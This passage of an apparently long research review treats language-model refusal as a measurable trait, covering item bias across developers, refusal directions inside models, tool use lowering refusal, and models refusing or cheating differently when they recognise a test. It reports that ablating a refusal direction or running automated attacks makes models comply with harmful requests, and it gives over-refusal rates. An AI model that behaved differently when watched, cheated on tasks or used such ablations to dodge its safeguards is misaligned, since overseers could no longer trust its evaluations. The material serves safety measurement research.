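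Dhar and colleagues also found that item difficulty was much more consistent across languages than discrimination was. For the maths items, Kendall's W, which measures how closely the languages' item rankings agree, was 0.526 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination. If refusal items behave similarly, it is questionable to assume that each prompt has the same discrimination in all ten languages.

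### A few dozen related models

In the Mantel–Haenszel example, 60 models were too few to confirm a threefold difference in odds. The HarmBench comparison had only 32, with an average of about seven from OpenAI and four from Anthropic in each band. With so few models, the test can detect only very large DIF, particularly under the strict rule, so an unflagged item may still work differently for the two developers' models.

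Small samples also make item parameter estimates unstable. Suppose the ten strictest of 20 models refuse an item and the other ten do not. A steeper IRT curve always fits this split better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Such a clean split is much more likely to happen by chance with 20 models than with 2,000.

Priors that limit extreme estimates help considerably. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two halves of their sample, the best AdvBench items kept 28% of their discrimination without such priors and 68% with them. On HarmBench, the share rose from 38% to 76%. Even with these priors, about a third of the apparent discrimination of the best AdvBench items was specific to the models used to estimate it.

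A simulation study suggests that such problems are widespread. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on responses simulated under 18,000 conditions, with item parameters and ability distributions taken from six popular benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

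Both conditions apply to refusal research. The HarmBench audit and the ten-language study both tested few models, and both teams used variational inference, one of the four methods that Jiang and colleagues tested. Models' refusal levels can also cluster. In the ten-language study, the non-reasoning Grok configurations had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole sample.

Some of the models are closely related, which further reduces the amount of evidence. Anthropic's 11 entries in the HarmBench comparison include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking. OpenAI's 21 include three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If we duplicated each of the 60 models in the Mantel–Haenszel example, the statistic would rise from 2.8 to 6.7 and the item would be flagged without any new evidence. Near-copies have the same effect, but weaker. The no-DIF simulations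 don't correct for it if they treat the responses of related models as independent once θ is fixed. Stewart and colleagues warn that clustering among related models may have inflated their 13 flags.

Researchers do not yet have an accepted solution. In 2026, Preston Botter, a co-author of the HarmBench audit, published a list of eight open problems in the psychometrics of language models. According to Stewart and colleagues, they include how to recover reliable item parameters from models with shared lineages, and how to choose anchors and calculate uncertainty for small groups of related models. Partly because of these problems, Stewart and colleagues chose simple DIF tests over a full IRT model for each developer, but they acknowledge that the simple tests have the same weaknesses.

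Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used larger samples to study tests of knowledge and reasoning. They analysed five benchmarks with between 1,823 and 5,000 models each, including models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They split the models into two halves, keeping all models published by the same account in the same half, and estimated DIF between families separately in each half.

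The estimates agreed better than chance on all five benchmarks. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. DIF between model families is therefore real on these tests, but most of the items with the most DIF in one half were not in the top fifth in the other. The 13 HarmBench items were flagged by a stricter test, but they come from a far smaller sample and should not be read as a list of faulty requests.

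Zheng and Yang also rescored the models using only the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall ranking hardly changed, with Kendall correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places. Rescoring with random sets of the same number of items reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. If refusal tests behave similarly, DIF will rarely affect a comparison between a strict model and a lax one, but it could easily determine which of two similar models ranks higher.

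### Models with improbable patterns of answers

All these tests require the analyst to choose the groups in advance, a limitation that *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out. Developer may not be the most important grouping. For example, Grok's reasoning and non-reasoning models come from the same company but differed greatly in how often they gave unsafe responses.

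Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that doesn't require groups. It places models and items on a shared map. The log-odds of a correct response equal the model's overall level plus the item's easiness, minus the distance between the model and the item on the map. Two models with the same overall level can therefore do well on different items. They applied the method to 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions.

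On one task, the map separated the questions whose correct answer was "Yes" from those whose correct answer was "No". Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's score depended on this difference. Removing that contribution moved two models whose totals differed by 14 questions hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking. A benchmark of harmful and harmless requests has a similar answer key, because the correct response is either to refuse or to answer. The researchers did not study refusal, but their method could show whether models with equal scores do well on different kinds of requests, grouped by correct response, topic or wording.

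Person-fit statistics measure how probable a single model's whole pattern of responses is, given its estimated refusal level, θ. Suppose a model's θ implies that it will refuse four equally discriminating requests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Refusing only the first two requests and refusing only the last two both give a refusal rate of 50%, but the first pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52 and the second has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0004.

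A common version of the statistic is

l_z = (ℓ − E(ℓ)) / SD(ℓ),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the pattern's probability, and E(ℓ) and SD(ℓ) are its expected value and standard deviation for a model at that θ. The first pattern has an l_z of 0.8 and the second an l_z of −5.1. A strongly negative value means that θ is a poor summary of how the model behaves, even if the benchmark works well for other models.

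Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to look for models that had changed their behaviour during a test. They instructed models to be more cautious, either on every request or only on some. Person-fit detected the selective changes much better than the uniform ones. We would expect this mathematically, because a model that becomes more cautious about everything responds much like an ordinary model with a higher θ. To detect a uniform change, an auditor needs an earlier estimate of the model's refusal level for comparison.

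A poor fit alone is not enough to identify its cause. The model may have had special training on one topic, or it may be reacting to a surface cue that only some of the requests contain. The item parameters may also be wrong for this model, since they come from the other models in the sample. If few of those models share a developer with the tested model, differential item functioning (DIF) alone could make a consistent model look erratic.

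## How context changes refusal, and what happens inside the model

Borsboom's standard of validity requires refusals to have a common cause inside the model, and response patterns alone can't show whether they do. To look for a common cause, researchers change something inside a model and see which refusals change. They need open-weight models because they have to read and alter the calculations that lead to a response.

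### One direction or several

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. We can treat that list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern in which the numbers change together. To find the direction for a property, researchers usually compare two averages,

r = μ₁ − μ₀,

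where μ₁ is the average activation for prompts with the property and μ₀ the average for prompts without it. Suppose there were only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is then (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new request at (2.5, 4) lies three-quarters of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the activations of each chat model they tested that mediated refusal. When they removed this direction, the models complied with many harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. The researchers concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

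In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found multiple directions that control refusal in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Every model they tested had groups of up to five perpendicular directions that all controlled refusal, and mixtures of the directions in a group did too. Removing one direction can therefore stop refusals even though the model has others.

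*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all the kinds share, plus specific features that affect the style of the refusal. The statistical studies found a similar pattern, with a strong general tendency and smaller divisions within it.

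Over-refusal fits less well with the idea of a single internal scale running from lenient to strict. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, whatever the task. But harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had activations similar to those of requests it answered, whereas a single scale would have placed them nearer the harmful requests.

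Refusals in different languages seem to share a cause, at least where safety training has worked. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that removing a refusal direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance with harmful requests to about 90% or more in the other safety-trained languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction from Belarusian, but directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect, even on prompts in those two languages. A refusal level may not mean much in languages where refusals are so weakly organised.

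These experiments show what produces refusals within one model, but a trait also has to explain why one model refuses more than another. Two models could have similar refusal directions and still refuse at different rates because one is better at recognising harm.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The researchers found a harmfulness direction in the tokens of the user's instruction and a refusal direction in the tokens just after it, and could change one without changing the other. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal.

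A change of context could therefore lower a model's refusal rate either by raising its threshold for refusing or by stopping it from recognising the harm in some requests. The table shows how each would affect three harmful requests, each with a discrimination of 2, and with difficulties of −1, 0 and 0.5. The model starts at θ = 1. A higher threshold lowers its θ to 0, while a failure to recognise the harm in the second request raises that request's difficulty to 2.

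| | First request | Second request | Third request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Higher threshold | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Harm in second request missed | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The two averages are similar, but a higher threshold lowers every probability, while missed harm changes only one. A DIF test or a person-fit statistic could therefore detect the missed harm but not the higher threshold.

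### When the model has tools

Developers use context to make models refuse more often. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its claude.ai system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. Giving models tools can make them refuse less often. A tool is a function that a model can call to act on the world, for example to send an email or search a database.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, studied eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They presented harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use tools, in five ways each. The first, the baseline, was an ordinary conversation without tools. The second added only a system prompt describing an autonomous agent. The third and fourth showed the model the relevant tools but told it to answer in prose,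 and one of these had a system prompt that also encouraged tool calls. The fifth told the model to carry out the task with the tools. They used three phrasings of each instruction and collected eight responses to each phrasing.

The middle column below gives the results for visible tools without the encouragement to call them.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to use tools |
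|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

The agent prompt alone had no consistent effect on refusal. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for prose. This change accounted for 23% to 62% of the final drop, or 35% to 88% with the system prompt that encouraged tool calls.

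The conversational baseline is probably too high. The published breakdown implies that, without tools, the models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests, not counting responses that only mentioned the missing tools. Some of the drop may therefore come from models becoming less reluctant in general. The scoring also differed. A judge model labelled the conversational responses, but with tools, a response counted as compliance only if it called the relevant tool.

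To test whether the models still represented harm when tools were present, the researchers computed a harm direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests in conversation. With tools present, this direction still separated the two kinds of request with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 in conversation, so the models had kept most of the information about harm.

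At the same harm reading, meaning the same position along the harm direction, the models refused less with tools than in conversation. The gap was widest for the third of requests with the lowest readings, at 43 to 98 percentage points, and narrower for the third with the highest. The threshold, the reading at which a model refused half the time, was also higher with tools. For five models, the threshold in conversation was below the readings of all the harmful requests, so the researchers could not measure exactly how far it had moved.

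Comparing harm readings across settings requires a common scale, which is the same problem as choosing anchor items. In seven of the models, 81% to 100% of requests had a lower harm reading with tools. Either the models registered less harm, or the tools shifted all the activations. The researchers favour the second explanation, because the shift along the harm direction was no larger than along typical random directions. In either case, the refusal threshold must have risen, because the models refused less often with tools even when the requests compared had equal readings. If the lower readings are real, this comparison already allows for them, and if they are a side effect of the tools, the request with tools is the more harmful one in each comparison. How much of the total drop in refusal the threshold explains is less clear.

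Context also changed the slope of the refusal curve (its discrimination, in IRT terms) as well as shifting it. With tools, refusal rose almost like a step as the harm reading increased, while in conversation the curve was fairly flat, although refusal rates near 100% would flatten any curve. The harm directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical, compared with at least 0.94 for two halves of the data from one setting. In all the models except gpt-oss, disabling the neurons that mattered most in one setting weakened the harm reading there more than disabling those that mattered most in the other. So the models use partly different mechanisms in the two settings, which counts against a single internal cause that works the same way everywhere.

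Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools, as we would expect if they lay closer to the threshold. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model had refused both with tools and in conversation, and ran the same kind of automated attack in each setting. The attack broke 92% of Qwen3 8B's refusals with tools and 25% in conversation. They tested only 8 to 12 requests per model.

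The size of the drop varied between models, which is the most important result for comparing them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B each refused about 94% of requests in conversation, but when told to use tools, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%. In log-odds, Llama's rate fell by 5.0 and Gemma's by 1.4. Across the eight models, the published rates in conversation and with tools have a rank correlation of only 0.24. A threshold shift that moves all of one model's items together can still change how the models rank if the shift is larger for some models than for others.

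The size of the drop may be a stable property of each model. In a second test, Rodríguez and colleagues asked the same models to disclose private information in 250 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% in conversation to 0.4% with tools, while gpt-oss's fell from 34.0% to 29.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The models rank in nearly the same order by size of drop in both tests (rank correlation 0.93). Describing a model's refusal may therefore require two numbers, one for its level in conversation and one for how much tools change it. The ten-language study similarly gave each model a separate shift for each language.

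The researchers turned off reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than its predecessor. That comparison is between two models, so it does not show whether Astra refuses less with tools than without them.

### When the model recognises a test

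Benchmarks are also a context. If models refuse more when they recognise a test, a benchmark will overstate how often they refuse in ordinary use, and measurement invariance between testing and use will not hold.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models different notes about the situation, along with 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate, compared with no note.

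| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Configuration tag marking a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Plain statement that this is a safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The plain statement announcing a safety evaluation raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. The odds of refusal rose more for harmful requests than for harmless ones in all four models, so this wasn't purely a threshold effect. But the statement also hints at the answer the evaluators want, so it may work partly as an instruction to be careful. The experiment doesn't show that models refuse more when they work out for themselves that they are being tested.

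Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that recognising a test in written reasoning had little effect on open-weight models' behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. Comparing responses that mention a test with those that don't is not enough to show that recognition causes refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, reasoning that focuses on a request's harmfulness might lead to both a remark about testing and a refusal.

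*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* looked for the link between mentioning a test and refusing inside QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The researchers identified neurons whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their usual values almost eliminated such mentions and reduced refusal. Refusal still fell from 56.5% to 46.4% on questions where the reasoning never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Intervening on random neurons instead lowered it only to 54.5%.

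The missing remarks about testing explained 4% to 10% of the total fall in refusal, and possibly none of it. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction. Unspoken recognition of the test could account for at most 39% to 47%. So if refusals fall when an intervention suppresses test recognition, that recognition did not necessarily cause the refusals.

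*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of test recognition made it cooperate more with misuse. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the effect as "not enormous". The same caution applies here, because some of the effect could come from neurons that contribute to both test recognition and refusal.

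Recognising a test doesn't always lead to refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model complied even though internal readouts suggested that it took the situation for a test of whether it would refuse. In other cases, it seemed to recognise a test and behaved well without mentioning it. The cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

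Test recognition is becoming more frequent, but its effect on refusal remains poorly measured. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that internal signs of test recognition were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures should be interpreted alongside its findings on test recognition.

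The effect can also differ sharply between successive releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying that a task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This tentative experiment did not involve refusal, but it suggests that a correction for test recognition measured on one model may not work for the next.

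As with wording, rankings could change if some models recognise tests more often than others or react to them more strongly. If some requests look more like benchmark items than others, those requests would show DIF between testing and ordinary use.

### Benchmark cues in the direction itself

A direction found with benchmark prompts may include the benchmark's surface cues, because the difference between two averages reflects everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts contain a violent word, compared with 20% of the harmless ones. If the effects of harm and violent words add together, the "harm" direction is the effect of harm plus 0.6 times the effect of a violent word.

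Refusal directions have the same weakness. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computed one by comparing prompts from the BeaverTails dataset that a model refused with prompts it didn't refuse. Any wording that made refusal more likely would be part of that direction. Showing that the direction controls refusal doesn't remove the problem, because if a model refuses in response to alarming words, removing its representation of those words will stop the refusals too.

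The transfer between languages is evidence that the direction doesn't just detect particular English words, because a direction found with Thai prompts can't depend on English spelling. It could still represent the meaning of violent words, which translation preserves. The over-refusal result is stronger evidence that the direction doesn't only detect alarming words. Wrongly refused requests usually resemble harmful ones on the surface, so a direction that only detected such words should have grouped them with the harmful requests. Instead, their activations overlapped with those of the answered requests.

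The objection applies less to the tool study than to most. Rodríguez and colleagues computed each request's harm reading with a direction fitted to other requests, so the reading can't depend on individual prompts, but it could still depend on cues common to the whole benchmark. However, they compared the same requests with and without tools, so a violent word would probably raise the reading in both settings. Their finding that the threshold moved is therefore better supported than the assumption that the reading measures only harm.

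Test recognition could be another such cue. If a benchmark's harmful prompts look more like test items than its harmless ones do, the difference between their averages will also reflect how test-like they look. That might be one reason the neurons in QwQ-32B seemed to contribute to both test recognition and refusal. Researchers could reduce the problem by computing directions from matched pairs, such as XSTest's, in which both prompts contain the alarming word, so its effect largely cancels out.

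## What inconsistent refusals show about values and surface cues

o3 worked out the answer to one version of the firework question and declined the other. Perhaps it had never learned to weigh the harm an answer might do, and simply reacted to the blunter wording. But inconsistent refusals can't establish this on their own, because a model that had learned to avoid harm might also have treated the two questions differently.

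A value, for this purpose, is a tendency to refuse that depends on how much harm an answer is likely to do. The definition leaves open whether a model cares about harm in any human sense. One equation can represent both a value and a surface cue:

log-odds of refusal = k + uh + ws,

where h is the likely harm from answering, s is 1 if the request contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the model's general readiness to refuse. If the model has only a value, u is positive and w is zero. If it follows only a cue, w is positive and u is zero.

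Many models probably have some of each. Llama 2's log-odds of full refusal were 5.8 higher for XSTest's harmful questions than for the harmless ones with the same alarming words, so u must have been large. But it fully refused 38% of the harmless ones, which means w or k must have been large too.

### What a value and a cue predict

Researchers can try to separate the two by changing one thing about a request and seeing whether the refusal rate moves.

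| Change to the request | Prediction for a value | Prediction for a surface cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | No change | Refusals fall if the cue disappears |
| New meaning in nearly the same words | Refusals rise or fall with the harm | No change if the cue is still there |
| Another language | No change | Refusals fall if the cue is an English word |
| Another stated purpose | Refusals change only if the purpose makes harm more or less likely | Refusals change only if the purpose adds or removes a cue |

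Changing a request's meaning is the most informative of these tests. Rewording that keeps the meaning is less decisive, because a cue can be a familiar situation, which remains after the words change. The model that Xue and colleagues trained refused about 71% of harmless requests both before and after a paraphrase. Its refusal rate was steady under rewording, as the table predicts for a value, even though these refusals were mistakes.

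Translation is an imperfect test of whether refusals reflect a value or a surface cue. A model that understands Swahili poorly may miss the harm in a Swahili request, so it could refuse less often even if its refusals reflect a value. A cue based on the meaning of a violent word would still be present after translation, so a model that relies on it could refuse in both languages without having that value.

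A stated purpose is the hardest change to interpret, because anyone can claim one. Suppose 10% of the people who ask how to open a lock intend to burgle a house. If 30% of the honest askers mention that they are locksmiths, and 20% of the burglars pretend to be, the claim lowers the chance that the asker is a burglar from 10% to about 7%. If every burglar makes the claim, it raises the chance to 27%. A model with a value could therefore respond to the same sentence in opposite ways, depending on who tends to write it.

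### Other reasons for inconsistency

Concluding from inconsistent refusals that a model lacks a value assumes that the differences between its responses aren't due to chance. But a model could have a value and apply it with some random error. Suppose a model rates harm from 0 to 10 and refuses when its rating is above 5, but each rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. It will refuse a request with a true rating of 8 about 99.9% of the time. It will refuse one with a true rating of 5.5 only 69% of the time, and two responses to that request will disagree 43% of the time. Such a model would be inconsistent mainly on borderline requests, even when the wording stayed the same. Larsen's repeated runs followed roughly this pattern.

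Another assumption is that the model recognised the harm in both versions. A model may refuse whenever it detects that an answer would be dangerous, but fail to detect the danger in a long scenario or a request worded in technical terms. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Small children can choke on whole cherry tomatoes, and models often have such facts but don't use them. When asked for a snack of whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, one model supplied a recipe.

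If a model complies because it fails to recognize that a request is harmful, spelling out the danger should restore the refusal. If it still complies, poor recognition isn't the cause. Internal measurements suggest that this is common in jailbreaks, since a model can still represent a request as harmful after the jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

The inference also assumes that a value would cover every kind of harm. A developer may have trained a model thoroughly on weapons and hardly at all on copyright, so that its rule covers only some topics. The model would then refuse weapons requests and answer most copyright requests, however they were worded. Someone who saw only the total refusal rate could mistake this for erratic behaviour. This explanation is possible for the HarmBench audit, because Stewart and colleagues could not rule out real differences between developers in particular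 areas of harm.

A surface cue may still be the best explanation for inconsistent refusals after allowing for chance, poor recognition and limited scope. Kim and Kim compared a model trained only on reasons with one that had also learned stock refusals. Both complied equally rarely with AdvBench's harmful requests, but they differed in which parts of each request had most influenced the response. In the model trained only on reasons, these were meaningful parts of the request in over 97% of cases. In the other model, they were less relevant to the content in about 90% of cases. The inspection was manual, so the percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of what is relevant. Still, the two models seem to have reached the same compliance rate in different ways.

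*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes up Aristotle's distinction between the virtuous person and the merely continent one, who may act the same way but has to resist a contrary desire. The paper compares this to the worry that a model's good behaviour may come from superficial cues or from strategies that work only in evaluations. A single correct refusal is consistent with all of these explanations, and so is a single incorrect answer.

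### The debate over human traits

Psychologists have drawn similar conclusions from inconsistent behaviour in people. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp. He used daily records to track how sociable they were in 21 situations, noting, for example, how much they talked at table. If sociability is a trait, the boys who were most outgoing in one situation should have been among the most outgoing in the others. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. With a correlation that low, two boys chosen at random would keep the same order from one situation to another about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

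Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Many psychologists read it as an attack on the whole idea of personality. Mischel later wrote in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) that his target was the assumption that a trait must appear as the same rank order of people in every situation.

The most common reply was to average over situations. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if behaviour in one situation has a reliability of 0.14, an average over 21 situations has a reliability of 0.77. Some people are more sociable than others overall, even though their behaviour in one situation is a poor predictor of their behaviour in the next. Averaging a model's refusals over hundreds of benchmark requests relies on the same principle. Mischel objected that averaging discards any systematic pattern in how behaviour varies between situations.

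Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, showed that some of the variation in a person's behavior across situations was systematic. Their main evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. The observers recorded how children behaved in five situations, including when another child teased them and when an adult warned or praised them.

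The researchers first compared each child with the average for that situation, to adjust for the fact that teasing provokes nearly everyone. They then made two profiles of each child from separate sets of occasions and correlated them. If children differed only in their general level of aggression, plus random variation, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk.

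One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns "if ... then" profiles and regard them as part of personality. The correlations are moderate at best, and they may not hold for children in general because the camp treated children with behaviour problems. But they are enough to show that inconsistency across situations doesn't rule out a stable trait.

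Language models appear to have profiles of this kind. In the tool study, adding tools changed how the models ranked, but each model's drop was similar in size across two tests. Each model seems to have a stable tendency that depends on tools in its own way.

The 1995 argument supports treating refusal as a trait, but it does not show that the trait is a value, because "if the request contains the word *kill*, then refuse" is also a stable "if ... then" pattern. The difference depends on which features of a request go into the "if". Mischel and Shoda faced a similar choice in describing situations. Earlier researchers had defined them by place, such as the dining hall or the playground, but Mischel and Shoda used features that mattered to the children, such as being teased or praised. They warn that behaviour will not vary in any meaningful way across features that matter only to the researcher.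 For refusal, one could describe the same requests by their likely harm and by their vocabulary, and test which description better predicts a model's responses to new requests.

Some human inconsistency is harder to defend. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though neither affects whether someone deserves help. A refusal that changes with a synonym is similarly hard to defend. A change is easier to defend when the user has mentioned a plan to hurt someone, because the model is then responding to a relevant difference in the situation, as a child does when reacting to teasing.

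### When context is supposed to matter

Mischel argues that people do better if they can tell similar situations apart than if they respond in the same broad way whatever the consequences. AI developers make a related assumption, and they intend some of the context dependence that researchers observe.

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for helping as much as the rules allow, so the model can fully answer one question and refuse another on the same topic if the second asks for more dangerous detail. This doesn't justify o3's different responses to the two firework questions, which differed only in wording.

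Refusals depend on the topic and the setting partly because of Anthropic's choices. A researcher could find Claude Fable 5.1 stricter about hacking than about other subjects because the classifiers that guard it have a wide safety margin. Claude Opus 5 could also behave differently with and without the safety instructions on claude.ai.

If a separate classifier blocks a request about hacking, the refusal is a property of the whole product and gives little evidence about what the model itself has learned. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a model with safety filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, though the box breaks less easily.

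A benchmark shouldn't count a difference between two contexts as a failure until someone has decided whether the proper response was the same in both, because the developer may have intended the difference. That decision is still needed when the difference was intended, since developers can intend differences that aren't good.

### Three readings of a refusal trait

How much inconsistency matters also depends on what we take a trait to be. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden take a realist view, on which validity requires a real attribute behind the scores. For refusal, that attribute might be something that safety training produces in a model. Stewart and colleagues consider refusal of harmful requests a good candidate because an identifiable training process gives rise to it. On the realist view, inconsistency is a problem if it comes from causes other than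 the attribute, such as particular words.

Even if a trait is real, that doesn't settle what happens inside a single model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable can explain differences between people without being a cause at work within each person. The same caution applies to θ. Suppose o3 has a higher refusal level than an older model because it had more safety training. That could explain why o3 refuses more often, but not why it answered one firework question and declined the other, because its refusal level was the same both times. To explain that, researchers need an account of how o3 processes the two prompts.

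A refusal score can be read more modestly, as a summary of how a model responded to a set of requests. Inconsistency is no objection to such a summary, because the average already includes it. Voudouris and colleagues think most AI evaluation produces only this kind of summary, and they illustrate the problem with a cup of tea. Someone with no theory of heat tests the tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a person's hand. Five of them react, so the tea's "temperature" is 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

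They make the same criticism of IRT when researchers estimate everything from the responses. A high difficulty then shows only that many models failed the item, not what made it hard. They also object that the estimates depend on which other models took the test. This objection is weaker if the items work alike for all models, because adding new models should then change only the zero and the unit of the scale, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The more serious problem is that refusal items don't always work alike, as the tests across languages showed.

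Voudouris and colleagues prefer to treat traits as dispositions. A glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. To measure a disposition, researchers estimate

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the features of the context π and the properties of the system θ. They must first propose which features matter, then measure those features without looking at the system's responses, and finally vary them and record how the behaviour changes. For a tendency to give harmful help, the features might include whether the user seems malicious, whether the prompt presents the act as justified, and whether anyone appears to be watching.

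On this reading, researchers are trying to measure how refusal varies between contexts. Two models with the same average refusal rate could have quite different dispositions if one responds to the user's apparent intent and the other to the threat of oversight. Researchers wouldn't need to know the mechanism inside the model, only that changing the context changes the behaviour.

The dispositional reading suits refusal best of the three, because it can accommodate both Mischel and Shoda's profiles and the deliberate effects of context. It is also the most demanding, because there is no agreed scale yet for how harmful a request is, and no clear limit to the list of features that might matter. The rubrics that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use to set an item's bounds are one attempt to describe items independently of the tested models' responses (José Hernández-Orallo is a co-author of both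 papers). A disposition need not be a value, since a model that refuses whenever a request contains an alarming word also has a disposition to refuse.

### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also try to remove inconsistency through training, but success would not by itself show that a model had acquired a value. A model that refused every request or answered every request would also be consistent, so tests of such training need harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

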